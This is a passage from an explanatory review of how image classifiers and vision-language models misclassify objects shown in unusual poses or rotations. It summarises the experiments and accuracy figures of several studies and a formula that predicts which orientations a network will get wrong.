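# Predicting where image classifiers fail on unusual inputs, and whether people can anticipate the failures

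## Image classifiers, unusual inputs and what it means to predict a failure

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture, for example as "fire truck", "school bus" or "park bench". The best ones match or beat people on standard collections of photographs, yet many mislabel familiar objects at unfamiliar angles. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, made pictures of a detailed 3D model of a fire engine and gave them to Inception-v3, a classifier from Google. When the engine was in its normal position, the top label was "fire truck", with a score of 0.99 out of 1. When they turned the engine, the top label became "school bus", with a score of 0.98. In a third position, it was "fireboat", also with a score of 0.98.

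The fire engine had kept its shape and paintwork, and a person still recognises it. The score was almost the same for the right answer and the wrong ones, so it didn't indicate when the classifier was wrong. The wrong answers are also somewhat understandable, since a school bus is a large road vehicle and a fireboat is used to fight fires. Whether anyone, even someone with a feel for such programs, could have predicted the mistake depends largely on what counts as predicting it.

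### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels, which has three colour values per pixel and therefore 1,440,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each label. In the lecture's toy example, the picture has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, plus a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. A neural network stacks many steps of this kind, with simple non-linear functions between them, and also produces one raw score per label.

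The softmax formula then turns the raw scores into shares of 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Raw scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog" become roughly 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. If the picture shows a cat, the classifier is wrong with fairly high confidence. The shares add up to 1 for any picture, so some label always gets the largest share. A share of 0.98 for "school bus" means that this label's raw score was much higher than the others, not that 98 in 100 such pictures show school buses.

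The weights come from training. Developers collect labelled pictures, choose a "loss" that measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and adjust the weights until the average loss is low. Inception-v3 learned this way from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Any regularity in the photographs that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, including ones that no expert would choose, which researchers call shortcuts. In the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, Beery (2024) cites a skin-tumour classifier that was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph had a ruler in it, and X-ray networks that detected which hospital an image came from.

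Photographers' habits also create regularities in the training pictures. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, describes these pictures as photographs taken "with a human aesthetic", and few people photograph a fire engine from underneath. A person sees at once that the underside belongs to the same vehicle. But "All pixels change when the camera moves!", as Li and colleagues put it, so almost nothing in the grid of numbers carries over from one view to the next.

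### Three kinds of model

A *convolutional neural network*, such as Inception-v3, slides small filters across the picture, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window widens from layer to layer but stays centred on the same position, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains. Because the same filters run everywhere, a wheel on the left of the picture produces the same response as a wheel on the right. Rotating an object, however, can change the response. A filter that responds to horizontal edges responds differently to vertical ones, so the network has to learn from examples that a ladder turned on its side is still a ladder.

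A *vision transformer*, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Every patch can draw on every other patch from the start. The design has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it does worse when training data are scarce and catches up when they are plentiful. Neither design has a built-in way to handle turned objects, so there is little reason to expect a change of architecture alone to fix failures on them. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. Architecture had little effect on how much accuracy fell for unusual poses, while the size of the training set, which ranged from 1 million to 3.6 billion images, had a considerable effect.

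A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, only match the two. CLIP learned from pictures paired with their captions, so a user can supply any list of phrases and CLIP will score how well each fits the picture. Ontario Tech University's *CLIP* (2026) contrasts this with training on a fixed set of labels. Other vision-language models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, answer in words. These can reply "a fire engine lying on its side", which is a better answer than any label on ImageNet's list.

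This freedom makes errors harder to count, and experimenters have to decide how to extract an answer. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave every model two candidate labels per picture. For pure vision networks, they compared the final-layer values for the two labels. For SigLIP, a CLIP-style matching model, they took the label with the higher similarity score. They gave the chat models a written question with options A and B, and counted any answer other than A or B as an error.

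### What counts as out of distribution

Machine learning theory usually assumes that the pictures a model is used on come from the same source, in the same proportions, as its training pictures. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out of distribution when the joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) of pictures *X* and their correct labels *Y* differs between training and testing. For a turned fire engine, the change is in *P*(*X*), the mix of pictures, while *P*(*Y* | *X*), the correct label for a given picture, stays the same. This is called "covariate shift". It differs from showing the network a type of object missing from its label list, where the best response would be to decline to give a label, because the correct label for a turned fire engine is on the list.

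According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the most common mistake in this area is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. For example, some of the pictures that Abbas and Deny rendered show a hammerhead shark from angles that hide the hammer. Their best network mistook it for another kind of shark, but they concede that a person would too, so the error is due more to the viewing angle than to the network.

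A strict reading of the definition makes nearly everything out of distribution, since no two collections of photographs have quite the same make-up. In practice, the term means that inputs of that kind were absent or very rare in the training data, and rarity comes in degrees. Abbas and Deny needed a boundary between usual and unusual poses, so they counted a chair tilted by 10° as usual and the same chair tilted by 11° as unusual, although nothing special changes between those two angles.

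In the other borderline case, a picture counts as ordinary or unusual depending on what else the network has been shown. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 individual aeroplanes apart. The training pictures showed some aeroplanes from every side and the rest only from a narrow band of orientations, for instance with the nose pointing down. For the same network, a view from outside that band is in distribution for the aeroplanes shown from every side and out of distribution for the rest. Developers can also move the boundary on purpose. For example, if they add tilted copies of the training photographs to the training set, tilted photographs are no longer out of distribution.

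People have no comparable boundary because, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, nobody has a finite, controlled training set for a human being. They instead grade distorted pictures by how far people's accuracy falls below its level on clean ones, and sort them into reference, near, far and extreme groups. Whether a picture looks odd to a person is therefore a separate question from whether pictures like it were rare in a network's training data. Someone who guesses that an odd-looking picture was rare in training may be wrong, and with chat models the guess is hard to check because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

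### Turning an object and changing its surroundings

The *pose* of an object is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues describe it with three numbers for position and three for rotation. The rotations are yaw, pitch and roll. A vehicle yaws when it steers round a corner, pitches when its nose rises or drops, and rolls when it tips towards one side. An *unusual pose* is an orientation in which people seldom photograph the object, such as a chair seen from below.

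The most important property of a rotation is its direction relative to the line of sight. *In-plane rotation* turns the object like the hand of a clock, so the same side stays visible. *Out-of-plane rotation* turns it in depth, so some surfaces disappear and others come into view. Cooper and colleagues define the distinction exactly. Any change of orientation is equivalent to one turn about a single axis. If **e** is an arrow of length 1 along that axis and **c** is an arrow of length 1 along the camera's line of sight, then |**c**·**e**| is 1 for a purely in-plane turn and 0 when the axis is perpendicular to the line of sight. Most turns fall between the two. The category also depends on where the camera is. When a fire engine rolls onto its side, the rotation is in-plane for a camera in front of it and out-of-plane for a camera beside it.

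Developers can prepare a network for in-plane rotation by rotating the photographs they already have, because all the visible detail is still there afterward. Preparing for out-of-plane rotation takes new photographs or 3D models, because a photograph of the front of a fire engine doesn't show its underside.

An image can also be unusual because of its background. In a *context shift*, the background changes while the object stays the same, as when a fire engine stands on a beach. Experiments on pose can easily produce a context shift by accident, because an overturned fire engine pasted into an upright street no longer fits the scene. Rotating the whole photograph, including the street, is a different test. Alcorn and colleagues avoided accidental context shifts by using a plain grey background, which isolates the effect of pose but makes the images less realistic.

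These categories overlap with that of the *adversarial image*, which an optimisation procedure has made or altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places the work on strange poses on the border between adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. A search program can look for poses that cause misclassification, but the same poses can also occur without an adversary, for example in a road accident.

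### Four things to predict

*Failure prediction* is a judgement, made before the model's answer is known, about whether or how the model will be wrong. The phrase covers at least four tasks. In the case of the fire engine, someone might predict:

- whether the network will misread this particular picture;
- which wrong label it will give, "school bus" or "fireboat" or something else;
- how often it will misread pictures of this kind, say fire engines seen from below;
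- which property of the picture will cause the error, perhaps the hidden windscreen or the missing road.

Success at one of these does not carry over to the rest. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misread with high confidence and gave them to two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet misread 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misread 99.4%. Yet AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 in 27.7%. Anyone who used Inception-v3's mistakes to forecast the other two networks would have known almost perfectly that they would fail, and would mostly have been wrong about how. (The first half of that success is cheaper than it looks, since networks of that generation failed on most random poses anyway.)

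A network's error rate can be predictable even when its errors on individual pictures are not. Abbas and Deny found that when an object is both turned and resized, most networks' accuracy is close to their accuracy for turning alone multiplied by their accuracy for resizing alone. A network that scores 80% for turning and 90% for resizing should score about 72% when the two are combined. The rule therefore predicts about 28 failures in every 100 pictures, but it can't identify which pictures the network will get wrong.

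Knowing why a classifier fails is also different from predicting whether it will fail on a particular picture. Someone may know that the skin classifier relies on rulers in the photographs, but it will still label a malignant tumour beside a ruler correctly, though for a bad reason. To predict the result for one picture, they also need to know which label the shortcut makes more likely, and by how much.

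Predicting a classifier's failure is also a different and harder task than recognising the object oneself. With unlimited viewing time, the people Ollikka and colleagues tested chose the right name for 98.9% of turned objects. That figure measures human eyesight and doesn't show whether the same people could have picked out the pictures a network would get wrong. The two tasks are easy to confuse because a person asked to guess a machine's answer may give their own. Assuming that a machine decides as one would oneself is called *belief projection*. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran one experiment in two forms, telling some participants to "think like a machine" and asking others only "What is this?". The two groups agreed with the machine about equally often, so agreement alone cannot show that anyone was reasoning about how the machine decides.

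Spotting an error once the answer is on the screen is also easier than predicting one. Anyone who sees a fire engine captioned "school bus" knows that something has gone wrong. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked people whether a program would answer questions about pictures correctly, and hid the program's answers because seeing them would have made the task trivial. Checking answers afterwards is useful, but a person has to look at every picture. Predicting errors could let an operator know in advance where not to rely on the machine.

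### Forced choice and chance level

Many of these experiments use a *forced-choice task*, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. *Chance level* is the average score from random guessing. It is 50% with two options, 6.25% with the 16 categories that Xu and colleagues use, and about 2% with the 48 labels in the hardest version of Zhou and Firestone's task. In a short test, a guesser can score well above or below chance level. Each participant in the time-limited experiment of Ollikka and colleagues judged 49 pictures with two options each, and someone guessing at random would get between 18 and 31 right about 19 times in 20.

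The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number. Zhou and Firestone showed people a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel". If the alternative is a random label such as "pinwheel", a participant can pick "bagel" from the colour alone, but colour doesn't help when the alternative is "pretzel", the network's own second choice. Forced choice can make machines, as well as people, look more accurate than they are. If an experimenter compares only the scores for "fire truck" and "school bus", a network passes when "fire truck" scores higher of the two, even if its highest score overall went to "bobsled".

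Chance is sometimes the wrong baseline for judging people's predictions. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people were right 59.88% of the time about whether the program would succeed. A coin toss would have scored 50%, and always predicting success would have scored 61.52%, because the program answered that share of the questions correctly. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, people scored 54.24% and always predicting success scored 50%. A second group had to name the program's exact answer out of 1,000 possibilities. They were right 24.81% of the time, compared with 0.1% for chance and 15.79% for always answering "yes".

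## How much accuracy classifiers lose when objects are turned

How much accuracy a classifier loses on turned objects depends heavily on the poses tested. Published losses range from about 5 percentage points, for household objects that people filmed while walking round them, to about 80, for 3D models placed at random in front of a virtual camera. Losses also vary a good deal between networks, but much of the range comes from differences in the test images.

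### Random poses in front of a virtual camera

Alcorn and colleagues reported the 80-point loss. They wanted objects that a self-driving car might meet, so they bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept the 30 best, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as a traffic light. Each model is a mesh of roughly 10,000 triangles with a detailed image wrapped around it. A renderer, the kind of program that draws scenes in video games, turns the model into a picture, given the object's position and rotation, the lighting and the camera settings.

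To check that their images were good enough to use, the researchers first rendered every object in 36 ordinary views, upright and at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly. It scores 77.45% on ImageNet's own photographs, so poor rendering alone can't explain the accuracy it lost when the objects were turned.

The main experiment was a random search in which a program chose each picture's yaw, pitch and roll at random from the full circle and put the object at a random point in the camera's view. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly. The often-quoted figure of 97% misclassified poses comes from this result. Brighter or darker lighting typically changed accuracy by little more than 2 percentage points.

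That 97% reflects changes in distance as well as rotation. The object's depth varied over 28 units, while the check on ordinary views had used distances of 4, 6 and 8. The object was therefore small in many of the random pictures, and the correct answers clustered at short distances. Random sampling also gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one, so the figure describes all possible poses and is not an error rate for traffic.

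A second test isolates rotation better. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time to random values. A new yaw caused an error 69% of the time, a new pitch 83% and a new roll 81%. The median smallest change that caused an error was 10.31° for yaw, 9.17° for roll and 8.02° for pitch, which is about how far a car pitches on a steep ramp. A sideways shift of 2 pixels could also cause an error. But the starting poses came from the random search, so many of them were already odd, and the network may tolerate larger changes when a vehicle starts in its normal position.

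The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, the random search produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels with a score of at least 0.7. A low score was some warning of an error, since the typical score was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. The fire engine labelled "school bus" at 0.98 had an unusually high score for a wrong answer, but many other wrong answers also scored high.

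Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label, adjusting the six pose numbers to make the network's score for that label as high as possible. Ordinary renderers don't supply the slope of the score with respect to these numbers, so the program estimated it by changing each number slightly, rendering the object again and measuring the change in score. It then took a small step in the direction that raised the score. After 100 such steps, it had reached the chosen label in 92% of trials, against 78% for random search. The targets were each object's 50 most common wrong labels, so they were relatively easy to produce.

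AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. YOLOv3, a detector that finds and labels objects within a scene, was trained on a different collection and still got 75.5% of those poses wrong, so the failures don't depend on one network or one set of training pictures.

### One axis at a time

Abbas and Deny ran a more controlled test on 38 newer networks. They used 17 objects, including a park bench, a forklift and a hammerhead shark. Each object stayed in the centre of the picture at a fixed distance and turned about a single axis in steps of 2°. They skipped turns that give ordinary views, such as a truck swivelling on its wheels. Every pose appeared on two photographic backgrounds that suited the object and on plain grey, which made 27,540 pictures.

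The networks' accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points lower on the unusual poses than on the same objects within 10° of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. The researchers deliberately set a high baseline by keeping only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. Accuracy would have had less room to fall on objects that networks often misread even when upright.

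These losses are much smaller than Inception-v3's, and much of the difference comes from the set-up. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they also shrank the objects, the total loss was 24.5 to 78.2 points. The weakest networks then did about as badly as Inception-v3, while the best one still got 75% right.

Networks trained on more pictures generally did better. Those trained on ImageNet's million or so photographs clustered at the bottom, those trained on 14 million did better, and the best were trained on 300 million or 3.6 billion. CLIP is an exception. It was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and still did poorly, perhaps because it had no extra training on ImageNet's labels. The size of the network matters too. Two of the networks were trained on the same 300 million pictures by a method called Noisy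 Student. The one with 480 million weights came first of all 38 networks, ahead of those trained on 3.6 billion pictures, while the one with 66 million weights did no better than many networks trained on far fewer pictures. The networks differ in too many ways to cleanly estimate how much more data would help.

Even the best-performing classifier made mistakes that look strange to a person. It recognised the forklift in nearly every orientation, but it mistook a tank at 90° for a shield, a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, and a chair for a plough.

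For most of the 38 networks, out-of-plane turns were only slightly harder than in-plane turns. The gap was clearer for the best networks, which performed well at every in-plane angle but still had trouble with out-of-plane turns.

For those turns in depth, every network did worst at around 90° and better at 180°. Abbas and Deny don't test why, but geometry may explain it. Seen from far away, an object's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front, so a half turn only flips the outline, while a quarter turn can change it completely. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine image models including CLIP, gives the extreme example of a painting seen edge-on, so that the picture isn't visible at all. "Worst at 90°" is a useful rule of thumb, but it is an average over 17 objects. Cooper and colleagues offer a formula that treats each orientation separately.

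### Training on turned pictures

Training on rotated copies of ordinary photographs can prepare a network for in-plane turns but not for turns in depth. An in-plane turn by the angle *θ* moves a point at (*x*, *y*) from the centre of the picture to (*x* cos *θ* − *y* sin *θ*, *x* sin *θ* + *y* cos *θ*), and both *x* and *y* can be read from the photograph.

Turning an object in depth by an angle *θ* about a vertical axis moves a point from sideways position *x* to *x* cos *θ* + *z* sin *θ*, where *z* is the point's distance in front of or behind the axis. An ordinary photograph doesn't record *z*. Software can estimate it for visible surfaces, but the photograph doesn't show the hidden ones.

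The Noisy Student networks' training included random rotations of whole pictures, and they were very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated whole pictures. They did less well when only the object turned in-plane and the background stayed upright, and worse still when the object turned in depth. An object turned in-plane looks the same as it does in a rotated photograph. But rotating a photograph of a tractor in a field tilts the field too, so the networks had little practice with a tilted tractor on a level field.

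To deal with turns in depth, Alcorn and colleagues tried adding images of their 30 3D objects in misclassified poses to ImageNet and training AlexNet on the mixture. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on new random poses of those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven 3D objects left out of training. The network had learned what one particular bus looks like from all sides, and very little of that carried over to another bus. Thirty objects are very few, so this result doesn't rule out the approach. Abbas and Deny thought in 2022 that it would need a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist then.

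### Whether rendered pictures exaggerate the problem

The plain grey background is not the main cause of the failures, since Inception-v3 got 83% of the upright objects right against the same grey. There is still some truth to the objection that the networks are failing on bad graphics, because no camera photographs a bus floating upside down in front of a grey wall.

When Abbas and Deny replaced photographic backgrounds with grey, most networks became less accurate on turned objects, but the best ones became more accurate. The best ones also did better when the whole picture was turned than when only the object was, while most of the weaker ones did worse. Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks pick up clues from upright scenery, and that a mismatch such as an overturned truck on a level road harms the strongest ones. If so, grey backgrounds overstate the loss from turning for weak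 networks and understate it for strong ones.

Classifiers lose much less accuracy on real photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking round benches, toasters, bicycles and other everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost nothing. However, the videos cover only the mild end of the range of rotations, because a person walking round a bench never sees it from underneath.

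Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, approached the question from the other side, by asking what is unusual about the real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same category and ticked what was different, from a list of 16 factors such as pose, background, texture and lighting. For every factor and every model, the researchers then computed an error ratio:

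error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

The ratio is a model's error rate on photographs with a given factor divided by its overall error rate, so a ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. One vision transformer with an overall accuracy of 84% had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for unusual texture, objects partly hidden behind others, and unusual breeds or subtypes, so it got about a third of those photographs wrong. Pose was among the factors that models handled comparatively well, and this pattern held for most of the 2,200 models examined.

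This result seems to contradict those on rendered objects because "pose" has a much weaker meaning here. Annotators marked it for about 80% of the photographs. It included an object's position in the frame, and their notes include "facing-left" and "side-view". A dog facing left counts as a change of pose, even though the training set has many such photographs. *ImageNet-X* is therefore good evidence that the ordinary variety of poses in people's photographs causes few errors, but weak evidence about overturned buses, which people hardly ever photograph.

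The same paper also found that common training techniques can unintentionally change how sensitive a classifier is to pose. ResNet-50 was trained many times, with the training pictures altered more or less strongly each time. Random cropping made the network less sensitive to pose. Random colour changes and blurring made it more sensitive, although neither has any obvious connection with pose. A developer who trains a classifier to cope with bad lighting may therefore make it worse at recognising tilted objects without noticing.

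Vehicles do overturn, and Alcorn and colleagues found internet photographs of objects in poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. They reproduced those poses with their 3D models. None of these studies measured how often cameras in use capture such views, so the losses can't be converted into an expected error rate on the road.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

All the networks discussed so far date from 2022 or earlier. Ollikka and colleagues found that most vision-language models of 2024 were brittle on unusual poses, with Gemini 1.5 as the exception. Researchers have since published many tests with rotated pictures, but most of them measure whether a model can tell how far an object has turned. That is a different skill from naming the object, since a person can recognise a chair at once and still be unsure whether it has turned by 120° or 135°.

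*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests models on pictures whose content reads differently after a half turn. Many models could read both the original picture and the rotated one, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when they had only the original and had to work out what the rotated version would show. A model that can't reason about rotation may therefore still recognise rotated content.

The best-known test of stating the angle is by Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*. They rotated whole photographs counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to pick the right angle from the four, so chance level is 25%. They had first removed photographs, such as a tabletop seen from above, that look much the same either way up. On the 50 photographs that people also judged, the percentages of correct answers were:

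| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

The models recognize upright pictures, and usually upside-down ones, but they confuse the two sideways positions. If a model always detects that a picture is on its side but picks the direction without regard to the picture, answering "90°" in a share *p* of cases, it will be right on *p* of the 90° pictures and 1 − *p* of the 270° ones. The two scores will then add up to 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to exactly 100%, o3's to 93% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's to 90%. GPT-5 may not be only guessing, though, because it did somewhat better when Niu and colleagues asked it only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of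 the time, whichever way the picture had been turned.

Niu and colleagues recovered much of this lost accuracy by turning each picture a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and asking GPT-4o how far each copy was turned. They then subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took the majority. This helps because one copy is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o is good at both. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% on pictures turned 90° and from 21% to 86% on those turned 270°, but fell from 87% to 86% on upright pictures and from 85% to 80% on upside-down ones. The method needs four calls to the model for each picture and works only if the picture was turned by a multiple of 90°.

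*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on turns in depth, using pairs of photographs that showed one of 73 real products on a turntable. GPT-5.4, the newest model, correctly judged whether the product had turned 97.9% of the time. When asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, it was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. With nine exact angles to choose from, GPT-5.4 scored 34.6% and people scored 56.5%, but people's mistakes were typically near misses, such as 45° for 30°.

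The models made a different kind of mistake. Three open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, and kept doing so when the researchers removed the pictures. The models seem to have learned this from text, where "90 degrees" is far more common than "135 degrees".

The models contain some of the angle information missing from their answers. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) examines the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model to use. The researchers could recover from those numbers alone how far a picture or a foreground object had turned in-plane, with an average error below 3°. Wang and colleagues could recover much less about turns in depth. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's numbers told small turns from large ones better than the models' own answers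 did, but it was poor at exact angles. The language side therefore fails to use the information it receives about in-plane turns, while the encoder seems to lose some of the information about turns in depth. Wang and colleagues also gave the recovered information to three models as a line of text, which raised the models' average scores by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

Changing the viewpoint on a whole scene also lowers accuracy. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), people's accuracy fell from 100% with no change of viewpoint to 80% at 90° and 75% at 180°. The open models averaged 61% with no change, 32% at 45° and 21% at 90°. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) reports that turning robot-camera pictures upside down lowered the accuracy of the models that had been best at spatial questions, while the weak models' accuracy was already too low to fall much. According to the paper, this failure should be rare in practice because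 robot builders normally control how a camera is mounted.

None of these tests measures how well a current model names a turned object, and as of early December 2026 no published test appears to do so for the newest models, such as GPT-6-astra or Claude-Opus-5.5. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests everyday visual inference, with questions such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% and Claude-Opus-5.5 44.6%, while people scored 93.1%. The researchers attributed 53% of the models' failures to misreading what was visible, which includes errors about the direction something faces. But they deliberately left out questions that a closer look at the picture would settle, so the test does not cover tasks like naming an overturned fire engine.

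The newest models may well do better than the networks of 2022, given how much larger training sets helped then, but that trend was among classifiers with fixed labels and is weak evidence about models that answer in words. Anyone with access to the newest models could test them on the 27,540 pictures that Abbas and Deny made, which are public. A high score could be misleading, because the pictures have been online since 2022 and may now be in the training data.

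## Which orientations a network will get wrong

A network's average loss in accuracy isn't enough to predict how it will do on one particular view, such as a truck lying on its side. Cooper and colleagues tried to predict accuracy for each orientation separately. They controlled exactly which views of each object the networks trained on, measured accuracy across all orientations, and looked for a formula that would reproduce the pattern from the geometry of the training views.

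### Objects seen from every side and objects seen from a few

Each network learned to tell apart 50 objects, so chance level was 2%. Between 10 and 40 of the objects, depending on the network, were "fully seen", meaning that the training pictures showed them from every side. The rest were "partly seen", or shown only in a narrow range of orientations. In one version, a partly seen object could turn all the way round one axis but could tilt by at most about 6° around the second and 14° around the third. Every object had 4,000 pictures, so a network with 40 fully seen objects had more varied training data than one with 10, but the same amount.

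The objects were aeroplanes, cars or Shepard–Metzler objects, which are angular figures that psychologists use to study mental rotation. In some runs, the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were angular figures. Most of the results come from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, but the researchers also tried three other designs, including a vision transformer. By the end of training, the networks made almost no mistakes on new pictures from the orientations they had been trained on. This showed that they could tell the objects apart, so their errors at other orientations were due to the orientation.

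Three angles describe any orientation, so all orientations fit into a cube with one angle along each edge. Cooper and colleagues divided this cube into small cells, measured accuracy on the partly seen objects in each cell, and averaged along one edge to get a flat heatmap. For one training range, the heatmap showed a bright figure of eight with two dark holes, rather than the single bright patch around the training views that would have appeared if the networks had coped only with small changes. The bright band consisted mainly of in-plane rotations of the training views, and accuracy there rose with the number of fully seen objects. When the researchers moved the training range into one of the holes, the pattern reversed.

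### The formula

The formula compares the view in question, *θ*, with each training view of the same object. The two orientations differ by a single turn through an angle *φ*, from 0 to π radians (180°). As before, **e** and **c** are arrows of length 1 along the axis of the turn and the camera's line of sight. Two quantities follow:

*A* = 1 − *φ*/π

*E* = |**c**·**e**|

The small-angle term *A* is 1 when the view matches the training view and 0 when it is half a turn away. The in-plane term *E* runs from 0 for a purely out-of-plane rotation to 1 for a purely in-plane one. With several training views, the formula uses the largest *A* and the largest *E*, even if they come from different views.

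Two more terms, *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>E</sub>, account for silhouettes. An aeroplane has much the same outline from below as from above, so a network trained on one view may recognise the other. To calculate these terms, the formula turns every training view by 180° about a fixed axis and recalculates *A* and *E* from the flipped views. If a network was trained on an aeroplane only from above, the view from directly below has an *A* of 0 but an *S*<sub>A</sub> of 1. This is consistent with Abbas and Deny's finding that networks do worse at 90° than at 180°.

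Accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with any of these quantities, so each one passes through an S-shaped logistic curve:

*σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b*(*a* − *x*<sup>*k*</sup>)))

Here *x* is the value of the term, *a* sets where the curve rises, *b* sets how steeply it rises, and the exponent *k* spreads out values that are bunched together. Each term has its own *a*, *b* and *k*, which makes 12 adjustable numbers in all. The prediction is the sum of the four curves:

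*f*(*θ*) = *σ*(*A*) + *σ*(*E*) + *σ*(*S*<sub>A</sub>) + *σ*(*S*<sub>E</sub>)

Suppose a network has seen one particular fire engine only from the side, but has seen many other vehicles from every angle. The table leaves out the silhouette terms and uses the illustrative values *a* = 0.8, *b* = 20 and *k* = 1 for both curves.

| New view of the fire engine | *A* | *E* | *σ*(*A*) + *σ*(*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
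| 10° out-of-plane turn | 0.94 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 90° in-plane turn | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 90° out-of-plane turn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 180° in-plane turn | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

After a 10° out-of-plane turn, the picture is still close to the training view, so the formula predicts success. The two 90° turns have the same *A* and differ only in *E*. The in-plane turn stands the fire engine on its nose with the same side showing, and the formula predicts that the network will still recognise it. A 90° out-of-plane turn about a vertical axis points the fire engine directly towards or away from the camera, and the formula predicts failure. A person might well guess the opposite, since fire engines often face a camera and hardly ever stand on their noses.

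A weakness of *E* is that it depends on the direction of the axis but not on the size of the turn. If the axis is at 45° to the line of sight, *E* is 0.71 however large the turn is. A 10° turn about that axis changes the camera's viewing direction relative to the object by only 7°, while a 180° turn changes it by 90° and can replace a side view with a front view. The formula can allow for this only if the fitted curve gives little weight to values of *E* well below 1.

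### How good the fit is

Cooper and colleagues compared *f* with measured accuracy using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For networks with 40 fully seen objects, the correlation was above 0.8 in every condition they report. A correlation of 0.8 means the formula accounts for 64% of the variation in accuracy between orientations.

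The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of accuracy. A network that scores 90% on one view and 50% on another fits the formula as well as one that scores 45% and 25%. The formula therefore predicts which orientations should be harder than others, but not the error rate for any of them.

Two simple baselines had very low correlations. One assigned random values, and the other marked only which orientations were in the training range. Versions of the formula with one or two terms did better than the baselines but worse than the full formula. The small-angle term was the best single predictor for the angular figures, and the in-plane term was best for objects with clear symmetries, such as aeroplanes and cars. The silhouette terms mattered in special cases but added little overall.

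Networks trained with more fully seen objects were more accurate on the partly seen ones at new orientations. The in-plane term became a better predictor, and the small-angle term became a worse one. The additional fully seen objects therefore helped mainly with in-plane turns, even though they had also appeared at every out-of-plane angle.

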